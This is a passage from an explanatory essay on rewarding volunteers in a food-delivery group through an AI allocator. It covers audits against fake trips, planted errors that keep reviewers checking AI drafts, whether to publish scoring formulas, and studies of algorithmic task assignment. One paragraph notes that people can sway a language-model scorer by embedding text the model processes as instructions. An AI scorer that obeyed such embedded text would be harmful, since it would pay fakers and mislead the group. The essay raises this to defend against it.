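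The detection rate is also lower than the share of trips audited, since auditors miss some fakes. If an auditor recognises 80% of the fakes they examine, the group must audit about 5% of trips to reach a detection rate of 4%, and about 21% to reach 17%. At 700 trips a month and six minutes per trip, those audits would take roughly 4 and 15 hours a month. If fakers use throwaway accounts and AI-written reports, even auditing every trip would catch only 80% of fakes, and faking would be profitable unless the group cut the reward to 5 cents or less.

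The formula assumes everyone cares only about money, which is wrong for most volunteers. A committed member could also lose friends and their reputation, which may well matter more to them than $10. The condition is more useful for predicting what happens when a reward attracts people without those ties.

### Lying to a machine

People may also be more willing to lie to an AI allocator. Cohn, Gesche and Maréchal (2022), in *Honesty in the Digital Age*, paid people according to the coin-toss results they reported. People cheated about three times as much when they reported to a machine as when they reported to a person, and giving the machine human features made no difference. In a second experiment, people inclined to cheat preferred to deal with the machine.

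People may be even less honest when a machine does the reporting. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) found that nearly everyone reported their own die rolls honestly, but most people cheated when they could have a machine report for them by giving it a broad goal, such as making more money, without having to tell it to lie. A member whose AI assistant files their trip reports would be in a similar position.

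Both experiments used small sums and strangers, so the size of the effect among neighbours is uncertain. But discomfort at lying is part of *c* in the break-even condition. If $1 of the $1.50 cost of a handwritten fake is discomfort, and reporting to a machine halves that discomfort, *c* falls to $1. The detection rate needed for a known member then doubles from about 4% to about 8%. The group could have members report to a coordinator, at least for the trips that earn money, or remind them that the coordinator scores some randomly chosen trips.

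The detection rate may also fall when the scorer is a language model. People can sway its scores by writing in a style that it tends to rate highly or by including text that it processes as instructions. Developers can make this harder, but a group shouldn't assume that they have made it impossible. It is safer to base payment on evidence that the member didn't write, such as the depot's record of which bags went out. The coordinator's random checks would also help if they include some reports that the model scored highly, because a successful fake would be among those.

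### What identity checks, delays and audits contribute

Audits set the detection rate, but on their own they do little against someone who has already been paid. Suppose the group audits a quarter of trips and recognises 80% of the fakes among them, so each fake has a 20% chance of being caught. The owner of a throwaway account logs 100 fake trips on the first day, spending a cent on each. If the group immediately pays $2 a trip, the faker has made $199 before anyone rings a household to check.

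A delay changes this considerably. The group could hold all payments until after the month's audit, and cancel everything owed to an account if any of its trips proves to be fake. A faker who logs *n* trips then expects to make

0.8ⁿ × $2*n* − $0.01*n*

because every one of the *n* fakes has to escape. The best choice is four fakes, which bring in $3.24 on average. Logging 100 would almost certainly bring in nothing.

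But the same person can open 50 accounts and log four trips with each, for an expected $162. Identity checks deal with this by making each account take effort to open. A faker can use an account again the next month if it isn't caught, so at these rates each one is worth about $8 to them in total. Opening an account should therefore take more effort than a faker would make for $8. Two unpaid trips alongside an existing member would probably be enough. Real newcomers need to learn the route anyway, so they lose little, while somebody with 50 accounts would have to make 100 trips in person. This also avoids asking for passports, which some willing volunteers may not have or may not want to show.

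Keeping the formula secret might slow fakers down too, but it would also leave honest members unsure of the rules.

All three safeguards can hurt honest people. A member who relies on the $14 for bus fares may not be able to wait a month. Auditors also make mistakes, for instance when a recipient has forgotten a visit. If 1% of honest trips look fake, auditors who check 175 trips a month will wrongly accuse one or two people, and each could lose a whole month's reward. The group should require a second sign of faking before it cancels a reward, as Jacob and Levitt did before they suspected a classroom of cheating. A person should also speak to the member first.

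The AI should choose most of the trips to audit at random, so that nobody can learn which kinds of trip are safe to invent. It can add others that look suspicious, such as three deliveries across town in ten minutes. The auditor should gain nothing from a high total. Benson estimated that managers' interest in reaching their own quotas explained 13 to 15% of the cases in which they kept a poor performer on or adjusted that person's quota. A coordinator who has promised a donor 700 trips may be similarly reluctant to find that 60 of them never happened.

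### Paying members to check an AI's drafts

Empty work can also come from otherwise honest people who overstate how carefully they checked something. Suppose the delivery group's AI uses the household's messages to draft a note for each trip, with the address, the time and any allergies. A member is supposed to compare the note with the messages before leaving. The check takes $1 worth of time and effort, and 1% of the notes contain a mistake.

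If 1% of the AI's notes are wrong and the group pays a bonus for each correct note, a member who approves everything unread will still earn the bonus 99% of the time. Checking raises the chance of the bonus by only one percentage point. For that increase to be worth $1, the bonus has to be $100, which comes to $70,000 a month for 700 notes. The bonus also has to rise as the AI improves, reaching $1,000 when only one note in a thousand is wrong.

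In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) call this incentive collapse, building on work by Bastani and Cachon. They show that ordinary spot checks don't solve the problem, because if the group verifies one note in ten and pays only on those, the bonus must be ten times as large. Comparing one worker's answers with another's doesn't solve it either. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the expected payment must grow without limit as the AI's errors become rarer. With a fixed payment per correct answer, it grows in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* now stands for the AI's error rate. More complicated rules might slow the growth, but the payment must still grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*.

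Their proof requires one payment rule to keep working however accurate the AI becomes. A group that knows the error rate can do better for a while by paying a bonus for a flawless batch. With 1% errors, a batch of 100 unchecked notes has a 37% chance of being flawless. A bonus of $158, or only $1.58 a note, is then enough to make checking the whole batch worthwhile. But somebody has to verify all 100 notes to find out whether the member earned the bonus, which is the work the group wanted the member to do. The batches would also have to get longer as the AI improved.

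Yin and colleagues' solution is to plant errors. The group deliberately puts a mistake into a random share *ρ* of the notes, and pays a bonus *b* each time a member corrects one. If *q*(*e*) is the chance of catching a mistake with effort *e*, and *C*(*e*) is what the effort costs, a member who doesn't mind risk chooses the effort at which

*ρb* × *q*′(*e*) = *C*′(*e*)

The left side is how much a little more effort raises the expected bonus, and the right side is how much it raises the cost. The AI's error rate appears on neither side, so the incentive does not weaken as the AI becomes more accurate.

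In the delivery group, planting a mistake in 5% of notes and paying $20 for each correction would give a member who checks every note an average of $1 a note. That just covers the effort of checking, whether the AI errs once in a hundred notes or once in a thousand. Paying for 35 planted mistakes a month would cost about $700, which is a lot for a group with $2,500 but only 1% of what the bonus for correct notes would cost.

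The method depends on members being unable to recognise a planted mistake without checking. Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make one. The group can reuse real mistakes from the AI's past work, which look natural but may be scarce, or alter correct notes, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce mistakes that look odd. A mixture of the two is harder to spot. Members do not have to be completely fooled, because they still have a reason to check as long as they can't be sure which notes are safe to skip. The group does not have to hide the practice either, since members in the model know how often planted mistakes occur.

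Yin and colleagues tested the idea on real survey and protein data, but no people took part, so they had to assume how workers would respond to payment. On those assumptions, their full method, which also chose which items to send for human labelling, cost 70 to 80% less than the alternatives for equally precise estimates. Real members might resent being tested or start "correcting" notes that were right, and the model doesn't allow for either. Many volunteers would check an allergy note without any bonus, because they know the person who will eat the food.

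The group could therefore begin by planting a few mistakes, with no money depending on whether members catch them, and privately tell members which ones they missed. The software must restore the correct note before the member sets out, so that a planted mistake about nuts never reaches a kitchen. The same method can test the auditors. If a coordinator adds ten invented trips to the audit list and the auditor spots only four, the detection rate is probably well below what the group assumed, and the reward may be too high for the amount of checking done.

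## Deciding who sets the formula and how much of it to publish

Somebody has to choose the formula and decide who may see it. Members who know that a trip earns $2 and an hour of care earns $1 can plan their month, check what they are owed and argue that care deserves more. They can also see which work earns least and stop doing it. U.S. News publishes the weights behind its ranking of American law schools. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) reports that some schools have responded by cutting the number of full-time students to raise their median test scores, and by creating jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures. A secret formula would make such tactics harder, but members would have to trust a calculation they couldn't see.

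### When uncertainty spreads effort

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that if nobody knew which topics a civil service examination would test, candidates would have to study them all. Ederer and colleagues analyse a similar idea using a model in which an employer wants every worker to do some of each of two tasks, but doesn't know which task each worker finds easier. They prove that no published scheme with a fixed pay rate for each task can get every worker to do both, even if workers can choose from a menu of such schemes.

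The employer can do better by announcing two possible sets of rates, one favouring each task, and picking one at random without revealing the choice until the work is done. A worker who dislikes risk will then do some of both tasks, so that their pay depends less on which set is picked.

In a simplified version with invented figures, each member of the delivery group gives 10 hours. Half of them find care more tiring than trips, by an amount worth *k* = 40 cents an hour to them, and the other half find trips more tiring by the same amount. If both tasks pay $2 an hour, everyone does only the task they find easier. Raising the rate for care by more than 40 cents would make everyone choose care.

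Now suppose that a secret coin toss adds *d* dollars to the rate for one task and subtracts *d* from the other. Average pay is still $20, but a member who does more of one task is betting on the coin. If members count the variance of their pay, multiplied by *ρ*/2, as a cost, they will choose

hours on the easier task − hours on the harder task = *k* / (2*ρd*²)

up to a maximum of 10. With *d* = $1 and *ρ* = 0.1, the difference is 2 hours. The member spends 6 hours on the easier task and 4 on the harder one, and earns either $22 or $18. With *d* = $2, one task pays $4 and the other nothing. The difference then shrinks to half an hour, and the member earns $21 or $19. Making the rates more uncertain can therefore leave members with less risk, because they protect themselves by dividing their time more evenly. But if members hardly mind risk, with *ρ* = 0.02 and *d* = $1, they spend all 10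 hours on the easier task and take their chances on $30 or $10. The group has then created a lottery and gained no balance.

Ederer and colleagues find that publishing the formula works better than keeping it secret if the employer already knows which task workers prefer, because it can adjust the rates to match. Publishing also works better if workers mind risk too little to spread their effort across tasks, or if the employer doesn't much need the same person to do both. Secrecy has the clearest advantage when workers only slightly prefer one task, or when they strongly dislike risk and the score measures their work accurately. Accuracy matters because measurement errors have less chance to cancel out when pay depends mostly on one task.

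The delivery group probably doesn't meet these conditions. It doesn't need everyone to do both tasks, because some members can drive while others visit. Few people would change their plans for the month to avoid a $2 swing in pay. The members most likely to do so are those who need the money for bus fares, so the scheme would work mainly by making the group's poorest members worry.

### Freelancers under a hidden rating

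Workplaces with secret formulas rarely publish the odds. Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, studied freelancers on a labour platform that rated them with an undisclosed algorithm. The study draws on more than three years of interviews, archival data and Rahman's observations as a registered user. The freelancers tried to satisfy the algorithm but couldn't identify its criteria or tell when these had changed. Some tried different ways to raise their scores, while others used the platform less. Their reactions depended on how successful they were, how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their scores had fallen. Rahman calls this an "invisible cage", a form of control in which people can't predict what will count as success.

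The study can't show how much the secrecy reduced gaming, but it suggests that the benefit of secrecy in Ederer and colleagues' model depends on how much workers know. Workers in the model know both tasks, both sets of rates and the odds, so they can protect themselves by doing some of each task. A freelancer who doesn't know what counts can't spread the risk this way. A volunteer group should worry most about members cutting back, because they lose no income by leaving.

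A formula is hard to keep secret in a small group. Suppose, with invented figures, that one member makes 7 trips, gives 3 hours of care and receives $17, while a friend makes 8 trips, gives 2 hours of care and receives $18. If they compare notes, they can work out that a trip pays $2 and an hour of care pays $1. The organisers could change the rates every month so that these calculations go out of date, but then nobody could plan.

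### Optimism's votes on projects, metrics and algorithms

Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, tried several ways of letting a community decide what to reward. Its Retro Funding programme paid software projects in the network's token, OP, for work that had already proved useful. The founding idea was that people agree more easily on what has been useful than on what will be useful.

Agreement was still difficult. Open Source Observer's *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* reviews the early rounds, for which the organisation supplied much of the data. In the third round, voters felt overwhelmed by having to decide how many tokens each of more than 600 projects deserved, and projects near the minimum of 17 votes campaigned to get over it. In the fifth round, each voter judged only 20 to 30 projects, but most tended to give a little to everyone and were wary of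 giving anyone a lot. The review's author estimated, from memory, that a large project might receive 3 to 5% of the money as one entry and 5 to 10% if it entered as five smaller ones.

In the fourth round, in 2024, voters chose metrics instead of projects, and a formula turned their choices into payments. Optimism's *Retro Funding 4* reports that voting took an average of 2 hours, down from 16 in the previous round, and that 71% of the voters surveyed considered the results more accurate than those of individual reviews. But many voters did not understand what they had chosen. Some picked metrics on a logarithmic scale without realising that it greatly reduces the advantage of large projects. Optimism illustrated the scale with a project that has 1,000 transactions and receives half as much as one with 10,000. On a plain logarithmic scale it would receive three quarters as much, so even the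 people explaining the scale seem to have found it hard to use.

About 80% of ballots included a bonus for open-source projects, but the organisers could not apply it reliably. An audit found problems with 20 of the 94 projects that had qualified for it. Some voters also pointed out that the voting software showed how each project performed on each metric, so people could choose metrics to suit the projects they already favoured.

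In 2025, voters chose an algorithm for each of two funds of up to 8 million OP. Some of them objected, in the discussion of Optimism's *Season 7*, that they were being asked to approve the money before seeing how the formula would work. Open Source Observer's *S7* shows how much the choice of algorithm could matter by comparing a project whose monthly transactions rise from 10,000 to 15,000 with one whose transactions fall from 15,000 to 10,000. An algorithm that rewards current use credits the first project with 15,000 and the second with 10,000. One that rewards growth credits the first with 5,000 and the second with nothing. One that rewards retention credits each project with the lower of its two months, which is 10,000 for both. The candidate algorithms mixed these measures in different proportions, and voters chose one that emphasised retention.

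Optimism's *Retro Funding Season 7 Governance Process* set out a plan to publish the data, metrics and results but keep the weights private until the end of the season to prevent gaming. The organisers did not keep to this for long. In the discussion under the ballot for one of the funds, Carl Cervone's *Retro Funding S7*, people were already comparing exact settings for how quickly old activity lost its value. When the first payments came out, Cervone (2025) wrote in *Unpacking the evaluation algorithms behind Optimism's latest funding round* that all the weights were in a public repository. None of these posts explains the change.

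Optimism's experience therefore can't show whether secret weights reduce gaming. A competent data analyst could probably have estimated the weights after a few payments anyway, because the fund for projects that ran on the network published data and rewards for its applicants (187 in the first month) and used only four metrics, each in three versions.

Optimism's organisers concluded in *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* that the algorithms were too abstract to vote on. Voters had trouble understanding the trade-offs, and many said they had picked the algorithm under which their favourite projects did best, which brought back much of what was wrong with voting on projects. Frequent large changes to the algorithm, even when well meant, also made builders trust the scheme less because they could not rely on the reward. Builders liked the monthly payments, and some found the data-driven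 scores more credible than purely subjective ones.

The vote also gave members less power than it appeared to. An algorithm could win with 22 approvals, about 15% of eligible voters. Open Source Observer, the only organisation allowed to make proposals that season, had drafted all the candidates. One critic argued that power had simply moved to whoever defined the method. Optimism decided to drop the vote and leave the algorithms to Open Source Observer, under the Optimism Foundation's supervision. Voters would still control budgets and scope.

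That arrangement was never properly tested. Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) reports no new rounds after the 2025 season and forecasts no spending on the programme through April 2027. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) attributes the pause to a new business strategy in which the community no longer allocates money, so the pause is not good evidence that the formula failed.

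### SourceCred's open but confusing scores

SourceCred made more of its formula public than Optimism did. It was free software that scored people's contributions to online communities. According to SourceCred's *How Cred Works*, the algorithm, the data and all the settings were open to inspection. Each community chose its own weights.

The score, called Cred, flowed through a network of people and contributions. A community decided which events created Cred, such as a "like" on a forum post, and how strongly Cred flowed along each link. Suppose 10% of a post's Cred returns to the common source, the link to the post's author has a weight of 2, and the link to a person it mentions has a weight of 1. The author then receives 60% of the post's Cred and the person mentioned receives 30%. If the community doubles the weight on mentions, each receives 45%.

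This is easy to follow for a single post, but a post's Cred also depends on the Cred of the people and posts linked to it, which depends on the Cred of others. Protocol Labs Research's *SourceCred* (2020), published by one of the project's funders, explains that the software had to solve for every score at once, using one equation for each person and contribution. As a result, members could look up every weight and still be unable to predict what their work would earn.

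SourceCred's developers expected openness to help against gaming. If someone found a trick, other members could spot it and change the weights, and the software would recalculate old scores. In 2020, 80% of the weekly payout went towards closing the gap between what people had received and what their lifetime scores justified. People whose scores fell after a correction would get nothing more from that part until their past payments were back in line with their scores. They kept the money they had already received, so this was a weaker safeguard than withholding payment until after an audit.

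SourceCred's founder reported that, after about a year of using its software to pay its own contributors, the project had distributed about $700,000 without any serious gaming. That is encouraging, but the founder is not an independent judge, and many of the people paid were building the system and wanted it to succeed. *PIG*, a funding proposal by two major contributors, LaLonde and Benton, puts the total distributed at more than $2 million across several communities by 2022.

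By then the organisation behind SourceCred was closing. It announced its dissolution in March 2022, and according to *Why SourceCred Failed*, the main reason it gave was that members had lost interest in continuing. This second-hand account also draws on a university researcher who had studied the community. Members found their scores hard to understand, which made them anxious. The software rewarded people who talked about their work, while someone who quietly organised meetings might earn nothing. Income was also unpredictable. In another community that used the software, people who worked more had less time to report their work and so earned less.

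SourceCred might have survived these problems if communities had been able to correct the weights. LaLonde and Benton write that many could not, because some lacked the technical skill, some changed the settings without getting the result they wanted, and some could not agree on what to change. Their proposal asked for money to improve SourceCred, so they had reason to describe problems they hoped to fix, but also reason not to make the software look hopeless.

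Communities outside the project had trouble with gaming too. MakerDAO, which runs a cryptocurrency lending system, used SourceCred to pay people for posts on its forum. *Why SourceCred Failed* lists low-effort posts and unwanted noise among the results. MakerDAO's *End DAI Funding For Sourcecred* (2022) put ending the payments to a vote that October, and they ended that year. The founder's report of a good first year may well have been accurate, but those early results did not predict what happened when the software paid people who cared less about the project.

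### Giving members a choice they can understand

Despite the troubles at Optimism and SourceCred, there is still reason to give members a say, because economists have found that people cooperate more under a rule they have voted for. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, had people play a game in which each player could gain by exploiting the others' cooperation. Players then voted on whether to penalise such exploitation. A computer sometimes ignored the votes and decided at random, so the researchers could compare players who had voted the same way and faced the same rule, but differed in whether the vote or the computer had chosen it. The rule increased cooperation more when the players had chosen it.

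Unlike Optimism's algorithms, that rule was simple enough for everyone to understand. Voting may also have helped partly by reassuring players that others intended to cooperate. A narrow vote on a formula that nobody understands would give members little such reassurance.

In the WeBuildAI project, Lee and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge cases instead of formulas. They worked with an American charity whose volunteers carry donated food to organisations that need it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each built a model of their own views, for example by repeatedly choosing which of two possible recipients should get a donation. For each new donation, these models voted on their behalf to rank the recipients. Lee and colleagues found that participants felt the models represented their beliefs and that the process seemed fairer to them. It also improved how the algorithm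 distributed the food and revealed inconsistencies in how staff had been deciding.

The method fits Open Source Observer's conclusion that people are good at judging which of two things is more valuable and bad at judging how much more. Recipients can still act out of self-interest by preferring cases that resemble their own, but including every group at least gives the others a chance to outvote them. The project was a single case study of assigning donations, so it can't show that people would be as content with a formula that set their own pay.

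AI can also design the rule. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster and colleagues, 2022), researchers at Google DeepMind gave people unequal sums and let them choose how much to put into a shared fund, which grew before a rule divided it among them. The AI learned to design a rule that most players would vote for. Its rule took account of each player's starting sum, gave little to those who contributed little, and won majority votes against rules that people had designed.

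A follow-up by Koster and colleagues (2025), *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, is more relevant to openness. It used a game in which an AI shared out a common resource and players chose how much to give back. The AI learned to be more generous when resources were plentiful and to give temporarily less to people who had kept too much. The researchers then studied the AI's behaviour and wrote a similar rule that they could explain to players, who preferred it to the original. A group could likewise let an AI search for a good formula and then adopt a simpler version that members can work out. But both experiments were short games with clear contributions, and neither included anything as hard to observe as an hour of care.

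To combine these ideas, the delivery group could first ask drivers, visitors and recipients to compare pairs of cases, such as a trip across town in the rain and an hour with a lonely recipient, and say which deserves more. The AI allocator could use the answers to draft two or three formulas, and members could vote after seeing what each would give typical people. In this invented ballot, the last column assumes that all 100 members continue to make 7 trips and give 3 hours of care.

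| Formula (invented) | Driver: 10 trips | Mixed: 7 trips, 3 hours of care | Visitor: 2 trips, 8 hours of care | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 a trip, nothing for care | $20 | $14 | $4 | $1,400 |
| $1.50 for an hour of either | $15 | $15 | $15 | $1,500 |
| $1 a trip, $3 an hour for care | $10 | $16 | $26 | $1,600 |

Members will still see which column they belong to, and many will vote for the formula that favours it. But the ballot has no names, so they can't choose a formula to favour a particular friend. They can also see immediately that the first option is hard on visitors, which they might miss in a list of weights. The bill will change once people respond to the rates, so the organisers should say that the last column is only a starting point.

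### Choosing what to publish

For a group whose members know each other, the safest default is to publish almost everything about the formula and much less about individuals.

| Information | Who should see it |
|---|---|
| Aims, such as reliable meals and company for lonely people | Everyone, including recipients and donors |
| Criteria, such as trips and hours of care | Every member, before the month begins |
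| Weights, such as $2 a trip | Every member, before the month begins |
| A member's own score and how the allocator calculated it | That member, the coordinator and the auditor |
| Which trips the auditor will check | Only the auditor, until the check is over |

Publishing the aims has almost no downside and lets members notice when the score no longer reflects them. But if the group publishes only its aims, members still can't tell what will count, much like Rahman's freelancers. The criteria tell them which work to record. Members need the weights to check their pay, but the weights are also what helps most in gaming the score. In a small group, members can work them out from their payments anyway, so hiding the weights mostly disadvantages newcomers and people with few friends in the group.

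Withholding the weights for a while is easier to justify in an open scheme that pays strangers. Its operators should still publish the criteria, the range for each weight and the date when they will reveal the exact weights. Withholding the weights won't stop people from faking work, since a fake contribution that costs a cent to produce is profitable under almost any weights.

Publishing the scoring rule is harder when a language model scores written reports, because the model has no short list of weights that members could use. The group can publish the model's instructions and a few scored examples, but members may then copy the style of the examples. This is another reason not to use the model's scores to set pay. Some organisations will also have a legal duty to explain automated decisions.

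Individual scores need more privacy than the formula does. SourceCred made everyone's score public so that members could catch one another gaming the system, and according to *Why SourceCred Failed*, the community at times felt like a dystopia where everyone rated everyone else. Public payments can also make volunteers look as though they are helping for the money. The delivery group could instead publish totals, such as how many members earned less than $10 and how much of the budget went to care, and have the auditor look for suspicious scores. If nearly all the members below $10 are visitors, everyone can see that the formula needs attention without learning what any one of them was paid.

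## Assigning the tasks

A formula that pays $2 per trip treats members alike only if they have similar chances to make similar trips. An AI allocator can affect those chances by ranking the open trips and letting members choose, notifying selected members about a trip, assigning each trip outright, or advising a human coordinator who decides. Members have the most freedom with a ranked list, but the ranking still influences which trips they choose.

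### Ranking trips for members to choose from

VolunteerMatch, an American website that has since merged with Idealist, listed volunteer work near the user's home. According to Stanford University's *Researchers tap data science to aid volunteering nonprofits*, everyone in the same zip code saw the same opportunities in the same order. Those at the top attracted more people than they could use, while others attracted nobody. The ranking was meant to maximise the total number of sign-ups, so the fiftieth sign-up for a job counted as much as the first, even if the job needed only one person. The other 49 would be disappointed and perhaps less likely to volunteer again.

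Daniela Saban and her colleagues designed a replacement, SmartSort, which moves an opportunity down the list each time someone signs up for it. *Redesigning VolunteerMatch's Search Algorithm* reports trials in Dallas–Fort Worth and Southern California. In both regions, about 8% more opportunities got at least one sign-up in a given week, and total sign-ups did not fall significantly. VolunteerMatch then made SmartSort its default. The trials counted sign-ups, so they can't show how many more volunteers turned up.

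In the delivery group, each trip needs only one driver, so the penalty would have to apply to households. Once a household has had a delivery that week, its next request could move down the list.

People seem to value choosing their tasks from a list, even though it takes time. Kyung's *Algorithm as Boss or Coworker?* describes an experiment with members of a large delivery riders' union in Asia. Some riders chose from orders that an AI recommended, while an algorithm assigned orders to others. Riders who chose took longer to deliver but made more profit and reported a greater sense of autonomy and skill. A volunteer group can probably accept somewhat slower deliveries in return for these benefits.

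The group also has to decide whether members may claim a regular trip permanently. Volunteers for Food Rescue U.S., who carry surplus food from shops and restaurants to charities, can adopt regular trips in this way. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Nonprofits Can Better Engage Volunteers* reports that about 92% of the organization's donations recurred the following week and that adopted trips made up two thirds of all matches between volunteers and trips. Adoption makes pickups reliable, but it leaves fewer trips for newcomers, and volunteers with a regular trip are less likely to look at new ones.

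Lo, Manshadi and colleagues (2020) modelled this trade-off in *Commitment on Volunteer Crowdsourcing Platforms*. When trips are about equally popular, the best policy is to allow adoption for all of them or for none. Adoption helps where volunteers and trips are scarce and hurts where both are plentiful. When some trips are much more popular than others, it can be best to allow adoption only for the unpopular ones. The delivery group could therefore keep the easy trips open to newcomers, except when a lonely recipient wants to see the same driver every week.

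### Choosing whom to notify

412 Food Rescue, a similar organisation in Pittsburgh, posts trips on an app and sends notifications. *Improving Efficiency of Volunteer-Based Food Rescue Operations* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes its original rule. The app first notified volunteers within five miles of the donor. If nobody had claimed the trip after 15 minutes, it notified everyone available. If the trip was still unclaimed an hour before the pickup deadline, a dispatcher phoned regular volunteers.

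*A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* reports an attempt to notify volunteers who were more likely to accept a trip. *AI for Food Rescue*, a set of lecture slides by one of the researchers (Fang, 2024), gives the details. The first round of notifications went to 964 volunteers on average but included the person who eventually took the trip only 44% of the time. The researchers trained a neural network to pick the 964 volunteers most likely to take each trip, which raised that figure to 73% on past data.

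But the network kept picking nearly the same 446 people, including 39 of the 50 most active volunteers. If these people got annoyed and deleted the app, many trips would go unclaimed. The researchers limited each person to six notifications a day. They also used trips from previous weeks to estimate what might come up later in the day, so the system would not use up someone's six too early. With the limit, the first round included the eventual driver 64.5% of the time, still far better than under the old rule.

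The researchers then ran a randomised trial in May and June 2022, and found that volunteers claimed more trips under the new system.

| Area | Trips claimed under the old rule | Trips claimed under the new system |
|---|---|---|
| All of Greater Pittsburgh | 80.7% | 88.2% |
| Downtown | 89.7% | 86.5% |
| Outer suburbs | 45.7% | 68.8% |

The overall gain was only just statistically significant. The gain in the suburbs was borderline significant, and the small drop downtown could easily be due to chance. The system also became less accurate over time, so it needs regular retraining.

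In *Contextual Budget Bandit for Food Rescue Volunteer Engagement* (2025), Tang, Raman and colleagues warn that such systems can leave some areas behind, citing completion rates of almost 90% downtown and 40% in some outer suburbs. In the trial, however, there was a similar gap of 44 percentage points under the old rule, and the new system reduced it to 18, though the suburbs still had far more unclaimed trips. Tang and colleagues propose sending more notifications for trips in areas with few volunteers and fewer elsewhere, but they tested this only on simulated and historical data.

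People who have just received a notification tend to ignore the next one, even when the first was well chosen. At Food Rescue U.S., 22% of trips were still unclaimed on the last day. Manshadi and Rodilitz designed an algorithm for the organisation that sometimes saves a volunteer for a later trip. As an invented example, suppose each volunteer reads only one message a day. The first volunteer would accept a morning trip with probability 0.6 or an evening trip with probability 0.5. The second would accept the morning trip with probability 0.5 and never drives at night. Notifying the first volunteer in the morning fills 0.6 trips on average, because nobody is left for the evening. Notifying the second in the morning and the first in the evening fills 1.0. In simulations with the organisation's past data, the algorithm consistently did better than an approximation of the organisation's usual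 practice, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

A system that learns from past replies can also mistake a slow reply for unwillingness. Feeding America, a network of American food banks, offered unexpected donations more often to charities that were likely to accept. According to Stanford University, small charities often missed out because nobody was free to check the system in time. In simulations, offering each donation to several charities at once wasted less food and shared it more fairly. The delivery group could similarly leave an offer open for two hours, then choose whoever has had the fewest recent trips among those who accepted. This would give a fair chance to members who can't look at a phone at work.

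### An algorithm that replaced managers in Peru

The best evidence on outright assignment comes from Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where legal analysts prepare penalties against companies. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) studies the agency's work in the second half of 2023. Managers normally assigned the cases, and often gave some analysts much more work than others. The agency had a large backlog and dozens of newly hired temporary analysts, and cases expired if they took too long.

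The agency therefore developed an algorithm to even out the workloads and get more cases finished. The algorithm shuffled the cases in each economic sector, divided them as equally as possible among that sector's analysts, and put the cases nearest their deadline first. It then worked out which of these cases each analyst had time for, using standard times based on the sector and the complexity of the case. The algorithm repeated this for 100 shuffles, and the agency used the version in which the most cases were expected to be finished by the end of the year.

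The experiment covered 1,405 cases and 95 analysts, 56 of whom received the algorithm's lists. The algorithm had also made lists for the other 39, but the agency erased them and asked managers to assign those cases themselves, so both groups' cases came from the same pool. Some randomly chosen cases also came with a suggested completion date.

Analysts finished about 40% of the cases by December 31. The rate was 44% for cases assigned by managers and 38% for those assigned by the algorithm. After adjusting for differences between cases and analysts, Ferreira and Cermeño León estimated that the algorithm reduced timely completion by 5 percentage points, while a suggested date increased it by about 4 points. Both results are borderline. When the researchers randomly reshuffled which analysts counted as having the algorithm's lists, a difference as large as 5 points appeared about 7% of the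 time. They found no sign that the algorithm or the suggested date affected fines or appeals.

The managers seem to have done better because they gave more of the complex cases to experienced analysts, who were 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive one. Under the algorithm, the difference was 3 points and could have been due to chance. The algorithm reduced timely completion by nearly 10 points for complex cases and by only 1 point for simple ones, though the statistical evidence for this contrast is also borderline. Equal workloads brought no visible benefit. The algorithm did no better in teams where work was more unevenly divided.

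The suggested dates raised timely completion by about 5 points for cases that managers had assigned and by almost nothing for cases the algorithm had assigned. That difference could also be due to chance. Still, suggesting dates takes little effort and leaves the choice of analyst to a person.

Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the managers' advantage to soft information, such as who writes well or stays reliable under pressure. But the agency already had records of each case's complexity and most analysts' experience, and the algorithm did not use them to match cases to analysts. It couldn't have done so for 34 of the analysts, because the agency had not yet hired them when it ran the program. A better algorithm might therefore have recovered part of the loss. The managers may also have done unusually well because they had fewer analysts than normal to consider. The experiment did not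 test an algorithm whose suggestions managers could overrule, which is the design a community would be most likely to want.

### Why warehouse workers preferred an algorithm

An earlier experiment seems to suggest the opposite. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) studied a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where workers collect goods from shelves using lists of about 20 items. For 15 days, half the workers got each list from a person. The others scanned a bar code and got their lists from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm. In fact, the same rule determined the lists in both groups.

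Workers considered the machine's assignments fairer by about one standard deviation, a very large difference, and picked goods 16 to 18% faster. The effect lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with different workers had similar results. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the first experiment, in 2019, involved 50 hourly paid workers and nearly 4,500 lists. Workers who cared most about fairness gained the most.

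The results are compatible because the experiments changed different things. Bai and colleagues kept the work the same and changed who appeared to assign it, so they measured how people react to an algorithm. The Peruvian agency changed the assignments. The type of work also matters. A manager handing out equally difficult lists has no useful knowledge to add and can still look biased, but a manager assigning legal cases can make much better assignments by knowing the analysts.

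The delivery group has both kinds of work. Using an algorithm to assign ordinary trips that any member could make may keep members from suspecting that the coordinator favours friends. Who goes matters much more for a trip to a confused recipient on the eighth floor. Members may also accept poor assignments from an algorithm without complaint, much as the Minecraft workers accepted low ratings.

### Matching members to hard and easy trips

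An invented example shows how much it can matter who gets which task. A group has one hard trip and one easy trip, and two members to make them. The table gives each member's chance of completing each trip.

| Member | Hard trip | Easy trip |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Newcomer | 0.3 | 0.8 |

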